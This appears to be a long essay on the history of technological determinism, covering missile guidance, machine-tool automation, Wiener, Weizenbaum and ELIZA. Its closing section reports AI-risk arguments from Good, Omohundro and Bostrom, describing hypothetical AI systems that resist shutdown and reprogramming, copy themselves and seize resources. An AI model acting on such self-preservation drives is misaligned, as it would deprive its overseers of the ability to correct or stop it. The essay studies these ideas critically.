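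Airlines also bought inertial navigation, and this is probably the best evidence that greater accuracy was not inevitable. Once the equipment drifted by no more than about a mile per hour of flight, airlines had little reason to pay for anything better, and manufacturers worked on making it cheaper and more reliable. The same kind of instrument developed differently for airlines than for the military because their needs differed.

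MacKenzie also explained why a technology can look as if it is following a fixed path. If engineers expect gyroscopes to become more accurate, they work on accuracy, and their sponsors pay for it because they expect rivals to do the same. The prediction comes true because people act on it. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, describes a similar self-fulfilling belief among the public. Citizens who believe that nobody can steer technology leave the decisions to engineers and companies, and the resulting lack of steering seems to confirm their belief.

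Even the accuracy figures were open to dispute. The Air Force tested its missiles by firing them from California towards the Marshall Islands, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic, where small differences in gravity might have pushed them off course. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) quotes MacKenzie asking whether any part of technical knowledge is "genuinely insulated from politics". The test flights suggest that officials relied on an accuracy nobody had measured under wartime conditions, but they don't suggest that politics affects all technical knowledge, since gravity is the same whatever anyone's politics.

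MacKenzie gives strong evidence against the idea that missiles had to become accurate. His evidence that people were in control is weaker, because no single group directed the outcome and every path he described still led to weapons that could destroy a country.

### Two ways to automate a lathe

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal into parts. In the 1940s, a skilled machinist usually operated it by hand. Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued in 2011) examines two methods engineers invented to automate these machines.

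In numerical control, a programmer works from a drawing and encodes every movement of the machine as numbers on a tape. In record-playback, a machinist makes the first part by hand while the machine records the movements, which it then repeats. Noble compared numerical control to the Jacquard loom, which weaves a pattern from punched cards that somebody has worked out on graph paper. He compared record-playback to a player piano that repeats a pianist's performance, including the pianist's touch.

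Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, had a record-playback system working by 1947. It reproduced a machinist's movements to within a thousandth of an inch, as accurately as any copying machine on the market. Kurt Vonnegut, then a GE publicist, turned the project into his novel *Player Piano*. But GE sold almost none of the equipment and gave up on it after about 1949.

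Customers had technical reasons to hesitate. The motors introduced small errors during both recording and playback. The controls had some two hundred electronic tubes, which looked too delicate for a workshop. Record-playback was also limited to what a machinist could do, while the Air Force had begun to hope for machines that could cut aircraft parts along five axes at once. Noble replied that machinists could already do more than 90 per cent of metalworking jobs, and that GE stopped funding the work before its engineers could fix the faults.

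He thought the main obstacle to record-playback was that it left machinists with too much power. In January 1946 GE's workers went on strike across the country, with fifteen thousand at the Schenectady gates, and the company gave in about two months later. Lemuel Boulware, a GE vice president, reportedly told managers that employees must lose the idea that they were in control. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, later explained that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". With numerical control it passed to management, and Troup asked why it shouldn't.

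Numerical control spread through Air Force funding rather than commercial demand. MIT demonstrated its machine in 1952, but by 1955 no aircraft company would risk its own money on one. The Air Force then ordered 105 numerically controlled machines when only three such systems existed, put them in its contractors' factories and paid the contractors to learn to use them. According to one of the engineers involved, this brought public spending on the technology to more than $62 million. The aircraft industry also adopted a standard form of punched tape that only a computer could prepare. Albert Thomas, an independent inventor, had designed a cheap tape-maker for small workshops, but he had no military backing and little money, and the device never reached the market.

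Industrial robots are Noble's best evidence that record-playback worked. General Motors bought the first Unimate robot in 1961. A worker taught it by guiding its arm through a job, and the robot then repeated the movements. The robot's manufacturer chose this method because numerical control would have been too expensive and too difficult. The advantage did not fully carry over to lathes, because it came partly from the difficulty programmers had in describing a robot's surroundings mathematically.

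Noble concluded that numerical control won because three powerful groups liked it. Engineers preferred formal, mathematical methods, managers wanted authority over the workshop, and the armed forces were used to central command. His account fits Melman's view that people are captives only of other people, and Noble thanked Melman for his insights. The Air Force order is his strongest evidence, because a market appeared when the Air Force placed it. The evidence about managers is weaker, since several of them explained their motives about thirty years later. The Air Force also had a good reason to want complicated aircraft parts, so numerical control might have won even if GE had been on good terms with its union.

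In December 1984 The New York Review of Books printed a dispute over what happened next. B. Kuttner, who ran a computer company serving the tool-making trade, wrote that about 90 per cent of numerically controlled machines were in small workshops, where an experienced machinist still ran the job and now planned it as well. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, called it a mixture of "the masterful and the overstated" but did not accept Kuttner's figure. In a 1983 survey, plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of the numerically controlled equipment and 60 per cent of all machine tools, so smaller plants had numerically controlled equipment in proportion to their share of all machine tools.

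Kuttner's point about skill still holds after the correction. Aircraft companies separated programming from cutting, while many small workshops gave both jobs to the same person. This suggests that numerical control did not determine who had power in the workshop, whatever managers had hoped when they bought it. Noble could accept this, because he wrote that technology "does not necessitate" and only offers possibilities.

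Noble explains why American industry took such an expensive route better than he explains why numerical control also became standard in West Germany and Japan, where relations between managers and unions were very different. Numerical control also became far more useful than it had been in 1955, because once computers were cheap, engineers could produce a machine tool's instructions directly from a digital drawing.

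### Inventions that several people made

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas offered evidence in "Are Inventions Inevitable?" that invention follows a fixed course. They extended the kind of list Kroeber had made and found 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Most of the repeats came within a decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that such cases make discoveries look "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem.

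A list of repeated inventions cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out inventions that only one person thought of. Brian Potter tried to correct this in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for rivals to each. He found rival efforts for 105, and in 72 cases more than one inventor had succeeded or come close.

The rate is far lower for ordinary research. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviewed several attempts to measure it and settled on roughly 2 or 3 per cent for scientific papers. Suppose a scientist abandons an idea, and each year there is a 3 per cent chance that somebody else publishes it. The chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54 per cent. If the idea is obviously important and the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the figure falls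 to 12 per cent. Clancy concluded that the main areas of knowledge would probably grow whoever was working on them, but that the finer details could easily have been different.

Researchers also need to look at the same problems. When the First World War cut scientists off from their enemies' journals, the two sides' papers became less alike each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar ones.

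A more serious limit is that these lists cover invention but not use. Record-playback would qualify for Ogburn and Thomas's list. Lloyd Sponaugle applied for an American patent on one version in 1944, and Leif Eric de Neergaard on another in 1945. Eric Leaver built a system in Canada in 1947, which the GE engineers heard about only after they had demonstrated their own. By Merton's reasoning, its invention was close to inevitable, yet hardly any factory used it to cut metal.

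### Choice up close, constraint from a distance

The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to reconcile the two kinds of evidence in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He pointed out that scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's views. He proposed using it for claims that put more emphasis on technology's independence from human wishes and its power to shape society.

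Dafoe's typology separates claims that differ over how independent technology is of human choices and how large its effects are. Missile guidance shows why it is useful to consider these two points separately. Accuracy depended heavily on what the Air Force wanted, but it had a large effect on the wars that officers could plan. Showing that people chose a technology therefore does not show that its effects were small.

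Dafoe also argued that the answer depends on the scale of analysis. The historian Thomas Misa observed in 1988 that scholars who study single factories or inventions tend to reject determinism, while those who study whole societies over centuries tend to accept it. A close look at GE between 1946 and 1949 shows a strike, budget pressure for quick results and a sales department that never tried very hard, while a comparison of the industrial countries of 1900 and 2000 shows that nearly all of them automated their factories.

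Part of this difference could come from the method. A history of three centuries has to leave out details such as the work of a company's sales department, while a study of a single company will miss the countries that fell behind. Dafoe thought the difference also had a real cause, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Countries and companies that adopt technologies which make them stronger or richer tend to defeat, outgrow or be copied by those that don't. People can still choose which technologies to adopt, but this competition limits which of their choices last.

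Heisenberg had given much the same reason for thinking that technology was beyond human control. In 1853, for example, American warships arrived in Japan to demand that it open its ports. Many Japanese wanted to keep foreigners and their machines out, but within about fifty years Japan had railways, a conscript army and a modern navy that defeated Russia's.

Competition leaves room for choice when two methods work about equally well, or when the difference is too small to ruin those who use the worse one. Noble and Dafoe can therefore both be right. In Dafoe's broader theory, competition between states and firms is only one of the pressures that determine which technologies survive, and the preferences Noble described can be another.

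Dafoe's argument becomes circular if we assume that any technology that spreads must have given its users an advantage. No case could then count against his mechanism, so researchers have to measure the advantage separately. The missile race is a useful test because competition between states was about as intense as it has ever been. Yet the Navy kept relatively inaccurate missiles for decades because they were good enough to threaten cities. Some of the pressure for accuracy came from the Navy and the Air Force competing for money and missions, a dispute the American government could have settled. Intense rivalry between states therefore limited American choices much less than the mechanism might suggest.

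### Technological momentum

How much control people have over a technology depends on its age as well as its scale. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to describe how people shape a system while it is young, but are increasingly shaped by it as it grows. The system gains factories, trained staff and loyal customers, which are all expensive to abandon.

Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 article on German attempts to make petrol from coal. Chemists at the company BASF had learned to work with very high pressures when they made ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, and looked for other uses for the skill. BASF and the larger firm it joined, IG Farben, spent heavily on synthetic petrol in the 1920s. When oil became cheap, the firm had engineers and an enormous plant but no profitable market, and in December 1933 it accepted a guaranteed price from Hitler's government.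 Its earlier investment gave its directors a strong reason to deal with the Nazis, though nobody forced them to.

Momentum differs from autonomy because a big enough change in prices, politics or war can still redirect an old system. The idea is also useful because it suggests intervening early, but people usually know least about a technology's effects when it is new. The British writer David Collingridge made this dilemma well known in 1980. Pelto's reindeer herders had already experienced it, because they depended on snowmobiles by the time they understood how the machines were affecting them.

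### The airliner that Congress cancelled

In the 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union and an Anglo-French partnership all set out to build a supersonic airliner. If countries in a technological race could not stop, all three would have continued.

According to HistoryLink, Boeing was developing the American aircraft with public money, and airlines had ordered 122. Boeing's original design, with wings that swung back in flight, proved too heavy, and costs rose. Opponents also objected to sonic booms and feared damage to the ozone layer. The Senate refused more money in December 1970. On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to stop paying for the aircraft, and six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the funds.

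Supporters had warned of the kind of competition that Dafoe later described. According to American Heritage's *A couple of big mistakes in developing our own SST*, Senator Barry Goldwater predicted that within ten years the United States would no longer lead the world in aircraft building. Some observers thought that democracies would find it harder than the Soviet Union to continue. The Press, the Christchurch newspaper that had published Butler's letter, quoted an American view that the Russians could go ahead because they could "ignore their own public opinion". The newspaper expected the vote to encourage opponents of Concorde in Britain and France.

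But Britain and France were democracies too, and they went ahead. A new British government wanted to leave the project in 1964, but the treaty with France had no withdrawal clause, and ministers feared an expensive lawsuit. Momentum also helps explain the American decision. Congress stopped the aircraft before it had flown, and American Heritage suggests that supporters might have won if the government had already spent more money and more jobs had been at stake.

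Goldwater was wrong. In 1973 Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, which carried about a hundred passengers and burned more fuel than a Boeing 747. Only British Airways and Air France bought it. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing remained the world's leading maker of airliners for decades, largely because of its slower aircraft.

The cancellation refutes the crude claim that people will build whatever they can, and it shows that a country can leave a race while its rivals continue. It is only a weak test of Dafoe's mechanism, because the rivals gained nothing by continuing. If Concorde had made its owners a lot of money, American airlines would have wanted a similar aircraft, and Congress would have found it much harder to stand by its decision.

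## Wiener, Weizenbaum and the automation alarm

Congress could cancel the supersonic airliner because the government was paying for it. But when Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, tried to warn American workers about the automatic factory in 1949, he knew that nobody could cancel it. He was an expert on feedback, in which a system uses the results of its actions to correct what it does next. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating off once the room is warm.

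### A letter to the car workers' union

On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. The letter is online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949). A large company had asked Wiener whether it should make devices that control other machines. He had no doubt about the technical answer, which was to build a small, cheap, fast computer, feed it readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells, and connect it to the shafts that move the machinery. Sensors would send the shafts' positions back to the computer so it could correct errors. With new instructions on tape, the same equipment could do a different job. Wiener expected such equipment to lead to "the factory without employees", including in car assembly.

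Wiener turned the company down because he thought the unemployment would be disastrous. He also told Reuther that his refusal would achieve little, since the idea was so obvious that someone else would soon sell it to industry. The union could act before that happened, by helping to make the machines and keeping the profits for workers, or it could try to suppress the idea. Wiener promised to support either policy without pay. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would have to look for a decent employer to give his ideas to, but he knew of none honest and strong enough to keep control of them.

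Wiener's economic argument was that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept the conditions of slave labour, whether the slaves are human or mechanical. If a machine can weld a car door for a dollar an hour, no employer will pay a welder two. The argument is right, but only for work that the machine can do, and a welder who finds a job repairing the machines no longer competes with them.

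Wiener had approached the unions before. In a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he complained that their officials knew about pay disputes and shop stewards but were unprepared for questions about the existence of labour itself. Reuther did respond, though his union never went into the computer business. SNAC's archive record *Norbert Wiener papers, 1949-1952* lists three years of correspondence between them.

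Wiener also took his warning to the public, moving from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity", as quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017). In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory work. In an essay for the New York Times that never appeared, he warned of an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty", according to an article by the journalist John Markoff that BeyondTHC reposted. He expected this cruelty only if factory owners kept valuing people as they already did.

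At this time Wiener mostly agreed with Melman that people are captives only of other people. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, quotes Wiener as saying that the machines were "helpless by themselves" but that one group might use them to increase its control over everyone else.

Wiener's forecasts were poor. His letter to Reuther predicted a critical situation within ten to twenty years, or large-scale unemployment within two years if a war drew workers into the armed forces. The Korean War began ten months later, and American unemployment fell to 2.9 per cent by 1953. The war was only a partial test of his forecast, because the United States mobilised far fewer people than in the Second World War. But twenty years after the letter, car factories still employed large numbers of workers.

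### How a machine could outrun its maker

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) described a danger that did not depend on greedy owners. He began by rejecting the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people had used this belief to dismiss Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would take over. Wiener thought the prediction was worth reconsidering because the machines of the 1860s had supplied only power, while the new ones did some of the thinking.

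His evidence came from draughts (checkers). Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that improved with practice, and described it in *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Such a program cannot look ahead to the end of the game, so it scores each possible position. It might count 3 points for each piece it is ahead and 1 point for each available move. A position with an extra piece and four available moves then scores 7, and one with no extra piece and six moves scores 6, so the program chooses the extra piece.

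A learning program also reviews past games to find which weights fit the games it won. Suppose the review shows that mobility matters more than the old weights implied, and the program changes both weights to 2. The position with the extra piece now scores 10 and the more mobile one scores 12, so the program chooses the more mobile position instead. Its programmer did not tell it to favor mobility and may not know that it does.

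Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of practice, these draughts programs could beat the people who wrote them. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This is too strong, because a person who loses to the program can still switch it off. But Wiener showed that a programmer can write every instruction and still be unable to predict what the program will do. He added that war and business, like draughts, have no complete theory, so machines would have to learn them in a similar way.

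Wiener next considered speed. He accepted that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they could build, but they might not reach that understanding until long after the machine had finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles are sound but he falls over because they no longer send signals about where his limbs are. Similarly, someone with a working off switch may not know when to use it until it is too late.

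The third step was about purposes. Wiener recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a magic charm grants a man's wish for £200 exactly as he worded it. A representative of the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the young man and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy.

Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns when to launch nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, since a few would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to practise on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while destroying the country. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

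This is a much more careful claim than the one about draughts. It requires a slightly wrong purpose, a machine that acts too quickly for people to correct it, and results that they cannot undo. Wiener's other example, a bottle factory set to maximise production, meets only the first condition. He imagined that the owner might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier, but anyone who walked through the warehouse in that time would have seen the bottles piling up.

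Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. He argued that a master wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but nobody can be completely both. He imagined that many Greek philosophers had dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. The comparison is weaker than the rest of the article, because an enslaved philosopher already had wishes of his own, and Wiener gave no reason to think a machine would.

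### Samuel's refutation

Samuel disliked the conclusions Wiener drew from his program, and *Science* published Samuel's refutation on 16 September 1960. In the passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that only what has been put into it comes out, unless it malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer has specified.

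This is a good answer to the comparison with slaves and to Butler, because a machine with no wishes apart from its instructions has no reason to resent its master. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion. Some philosophers would accept that the will is an illusion, since they think the brain is a kind of machine, but Wiener's main argument did not depend on that claim.

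Samuel did not answer the argument about purposes. The charm in "The Monkey's Paw" needs no will of its own to do harm, and a machine that strictly follows its instructions is the kind Wiener worried about. Samuel also did not answer the argument about speed, because an obedient machine can still act too fast for anyone to stop it.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than they seemed to about whether machines can surprise their makers. In the draughts example, the programmer writes the rule for changing the weights, and the program develops a preference for mobility by following it. Samuel could correctly call this preference a subsidiary intention, and Wiener could correctly point out that the programmer had not foreseen it. But judging whether the machine is safe requires knowing what it will do, and tracing its behaviour back to the programmer does not provide that knowledge. Later theorists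 of misaligned AI developed this part of Wiener's argument much further.

Samuel had not changed his mind twenty years later. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the machines' dangers came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from an independent will. Wiener's 1960 argument about purposes is consistent with that view, since the stupidity lies in giving the machine the wrong purpose.

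Samuel also explained why the automatic factory was late. In the early 1950s hardly anyone had realised how much even the simplest factory job depends on vision, or how hard it would be to make a machine see. Computers had spread much faster in offices, where it was easier to give them the information they needed. He still expected the automatic factory to arrive, and thought Wiener had been right about its effect on society.

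According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the draughts program's win against a human player, Robert Nealey, gave people the false impression that computers had mastered the game, and researchers largely ignored draughts for more than twenty-five years.

### Eight million unemployed, or four

The dispute over jobs became political on 22 March 1964, when the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden. Akarinohon's *The Triple Revolution* names W. H. Ferry, of a Californian research centre, as its main initiator and the futurist Robert Theobald as the source of many of its ideas. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery.

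The committee wrote that cybernation was "already reorganizing the economic and social system to meet its own needs". This sounds like Ellul, but the members described an ordinary economic mechanism. Most people could buy goods only because they had jobs. If machines took the jobs, people would lose the income to buy what the machines produced, factories would stand idle, and more workers would lose their jobs.

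The Ad Hoc Committee said that output per hour of work had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the postwar average. It also said that unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent throughout the 1960s, and was about 15 per cent among teenagers and 30 per cent among black teenagers. The official count of 4 million unemployed left out people who had given up looking for work, and the committee estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs. It claimed that private industry, through its own efforts, had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962.

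The committee called for more automation under public planning, with an adequate income for everyone as a right, whether or not they worked. It also proposed large programmes of teaching, housing and public works, and wanted the government to use its licensing power to regulate the speed of change.

The committee drew criticism from both right and left. A writer in Modern Age, a conservative journal, doubted that "abundance" meant anything, since in a truly abundant world nobody would use three wishes from a fairy godmother. He also thought workers had been taking about 40 per cent of the gains from higher productivity as shorter hours, so machines would create leisure as well as unemployment. On the left, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted the committee's analysis but denied that capitalism could solve the problem.

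The White House replied on 6 April, in a letter that the Ad Hoc Committee reprinted with the memorandum. It promised thoughtful consideration and said that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. Congress created the commission in August. Its fourteen members included Reuther and Robert Solow, who would attack Galbraith's book in 1967. Thomas Watson of IBM also joined, but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

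The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. It reported that output per hour had grown by 2 per cent a year in the thirty-five years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. The commission considered this a substantial increase, since output per hour doubles in about thirty-six years at 2 per cent and in about twenty-four years at 3 per cent. But it concluded that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred", and did not expect one in the next ten years.

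The two groups' productivity figures are close, but the commission's are better evidence because the committee relied on three years that followed a recession, when output per hour usually rises quickly. The commission's longer series also shows that most of the acceleration came from agriculture. Without agriculture, growth had risen only from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year, while output per hour on farms was growing by 5.7 per cent a year. Cotton pickers, combine harvesters and fertilisers had displaced far more people than computers had, and the number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964.

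The two groups disagreed about the cause of unemployment. The commission argued that unemployment rises unless output grows faster than productivity and the labour force combined, after allowing for shorter hours. Between 1953 and 1960 output had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year, which was too slow. The government cut taxes in 1964 to encourage spending. Unemployment was 5.1 per cent when Congress set up the commission and 4.0 per cent when the members finished their report. They blamed the earlier unemployment on "passive public policy", not on machines.

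The committee had said that machines were gaining skills faster than many people could. If so, the least educated should have been left without work. But in 1965 unemployment among workers with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent, while among college graduates it barely changed. The commission compared the labour market to a queue, in which employers hire the workers they prefer first and turn to the others only when they need more people.

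The Vietnam War complicates this evidence, because military spending was helping to create the jobs. The Ad Hoc Committee had warned that unemployment would be several times higher without spending on weapons and space. Yet if machines had made millions of workers useless, employers would not have hired them however much the government spent.

The commission calculated that output would have to grow by more than 4 per cent a year just to stop unemployment rising, and the American economy had seldom kept up even 3.5 per cent for long. It recommended that the government give useful public work to people who could not find other jobs, and guarantee a minimum income to every family. Both groups had therefore proposed an income guarantee, despite their different diagnoses. In a note, Reuther and four other members regretted that the commission's report lacked urgency.

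A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the commission had avoided the most important question, which was how to divide income between people who work and people who own the machines. He imagined a similar commission for horses in 1907. It would have found that the horse population was growing, that horses were eating better and that their working hours were falling, and it would have predicted more of the same. Public spending on oats could not have saved the horses' jobs once the car, the truck and the tractor arrived, but a horse that owned shares would have been fine without work.

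The analogy with horses shows that a trend can be a poor guide to what a new machine will do. But horses lost their jobs because they could do little except pull and carry, whereas a displaced farmworker could drive a truck or, with training, teach in a school. The analogy would hold for people only if machines could do nearly everything more cheaply, which was far from true in 1966, and the commission's task was to look only ten years ahead.

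For that period it was largely right. Unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent in 1969. It rose to 8.5 per cent in 1975, after a sharp increase in oil prices, but by then productivity was growing more slowly than in the 1960s, and runaway automation would have made it grow faster. About 86 million Americans had jobs in 1975, compared with 70 million in 1964. President Nixon proposed a minimum income for families with children in 1969. The House of Representatives passed the plan, but the Senate did not.

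### ELIZA and the secretary

A month before the commission reported, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had left Nazi Germany as a boy, published a description of a program called ELIZA. People typed sentences to it, and it typed replies. In its best-known version it imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients by reflecting their own words back to them.

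ELIZA worked by rearranging the user's words. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" and "me", took whatever came between them, and put it into a stock sentence: "What makes you think I hate you?" If it found no word it had a rule for, it typed something like "Please go on", or went back to an earlier remark. Weizenbaum had the program play a therapist because a therapist can seem wise while knowing nothing about the subject. A patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

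Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was. When she tried it, she soon asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues wrote in 1966 that such a computer system might handle several hundred patients an hour, which would help hospitals short of therapists. Weizenbaum was appalled, and explained why in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

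Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers could do them. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, once asked him in a debate what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He wrote that a computer might reach the correct verdict, but only on grounds that no person should accept. Unlike Wiener, who had worried that a machine would carry out the wrong purpose, Weizenbaum objected to some uses of machines even when the purpose was right.

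This argument is stronger for judges than for therapists. A person going to prison is owed reasons by somebody who can be questioned about them and is responsible for the decision. A lonely patient in a hospital without enough therapists might reasonably prefer ELIZA to nobody. Weizenbaum could reply that the patient would get only an imitation of understanding, but he had no evidence that this harmed patients. His story about the secretary shows only that people readily confide in a program.

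In a 1976 review, McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" and grouped him with Mumford, Roszak and Ellul. McCarthy was alarmed that Weizenbaum wanted scientists to avoid some research because it was "obscene", since almost anyone could use that word to stop work they disliked. His objection to the word is fair, but Weizenbaum also gave a more useful test. He thought researchers should avoid projects whose side effects would be irreversible and hard to foresee, especially if the projects met no pressing need.

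### Programs that can only grow

Weizenbaum understood all of ELIZA, which was a small program, but he also worried about very large programs that nobody understood. He quoted Wiener's 1960 warning that understanding might come too late, and said that the possibility Wiener described had long since become reality. Teams of programmers built large systems over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the systems came into use. Winner made a similar point about complexity in the same decade.

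Weizenbaum went further and explained how this could take away people's control. If nobody knows all the rules in a program, any large change may break it beyond repair. Its owners therefore leave the old rules alone and add new ones, which makes the program larger and harder to understand. A bank, for example, might keep refusing loans for a reason that nobody there remembers.

The repairs that programmers made before the year 2000 are a good test of this idea. Many old programs stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments had to search through code written by people who had since retired or died, and spent hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. The cost supports Weizenbaum's account of how badly people understood their own systems. But most of the repairs worked, so he was wrong to suggest that such systems were practically immune to change.

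Weizenbaum also thought that computers had helped institutions avoid reform. People often said that the computer had arrived just in time, because governments and companies had grown too complicated to manage without it. He replied that these institutions might have reorganised instead. Without computers to run an enormous welfare bureaucracy, for instance, Americans might have replaced much of it with a negative income tax, which pays people with low earnings. Nobody can check what would have happened, but the example shows how an optional technology can become necessary after people have built their institutions around it.

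### The excuse of inevitability

Weizenbaum wrote most angrily about the secret American bombing of Cambodia, which began in 1969. Officers filed false reports that placed the raids in South Vietnam, and the Pentagon's computers turned these into records that other officials trusted. When the story came out, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the country's most senior military officer, regretted that "we had to become slaves to these damned computers". The computers had only stored what the officers reported, so his remark is a very clear example of Melman's point that people blame machines for things people have done.

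Weizenbaum found a milder version in a planning paper from his own laboratory at MIT. The paper described computer-controlled weapons systems as responsible for much of the peace and stability in the world, and he pointed out that this left out the people in charge of them. He called the belief in inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because people who think something will happen anyway don't have to ask whether they should help.

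Weizenbaum was right that a programmer who helps to build a harmful system shares responsibility for it, even if a colleague would have taken the job. But the belief that a technology is coming anyway can be true even when people use it as an excuse. Wiener refused to advise the company in 1949, and three years later engineers at his own university demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine. He had expected something like this, so he had also written to the head of a union with about a million members.

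## AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend

Wiener's 1960 article was about machines that carry out a wrong purpose too quickly for anyone to stop them. Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, added that such a machine might be much cleverer than the people trying to stop it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

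I. J. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. An article in Gizmodo pointed out that people who quote this line often leave out the condition. Good later became more worried. In notes from 1998, which James Barrat describes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

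I. J. Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. His guess that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks better, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Whether such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion by designing better machines depends on how quickly design gets harder. If each machine is twice as good at design as the one before, but each new design is four times as hard as the last, every generation takes twice as long and progress slows. If each design is only one and a half times as hard, every generation takes three-quarters as long and progress speeds up. Later arguments about losing control of AI don't depend on an explosion, only on a system being capable enough to get around the people who try to correct it.

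### The chess robot

Good did not explain why a machine might fail to be docile. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that almost any goal would give it a reason. In a 2008 talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot that only plays chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and resist being turned off, because it could not play chess while off. In the paper the talk was based on, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted".

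Omohundro also expected systems to protect their goals. If someone reprogrammed a book-loving robot to burn books, its later actions would defeat its present goal, so it would have a reason to prevent the change. Resistance to reprogramming is more worrying than resistance to being switched off, because people usually deal with a faulty program by correcting it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into two general claims. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction and planning, which a system could devote entirely to counting grains of sand. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal, and that many intelligent agents are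 therefore likely to pursue them.

An agent with a modest goal might still seek more resources. Bostrom imagined one that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there were really 32. But he added that it would do this only if it had nothing better to do and didn't have to give up anything that mattered to it. He also thought that expansion might not be worthwhile for agents that lacked technology to make it easy, or that had equally powerful rivals.

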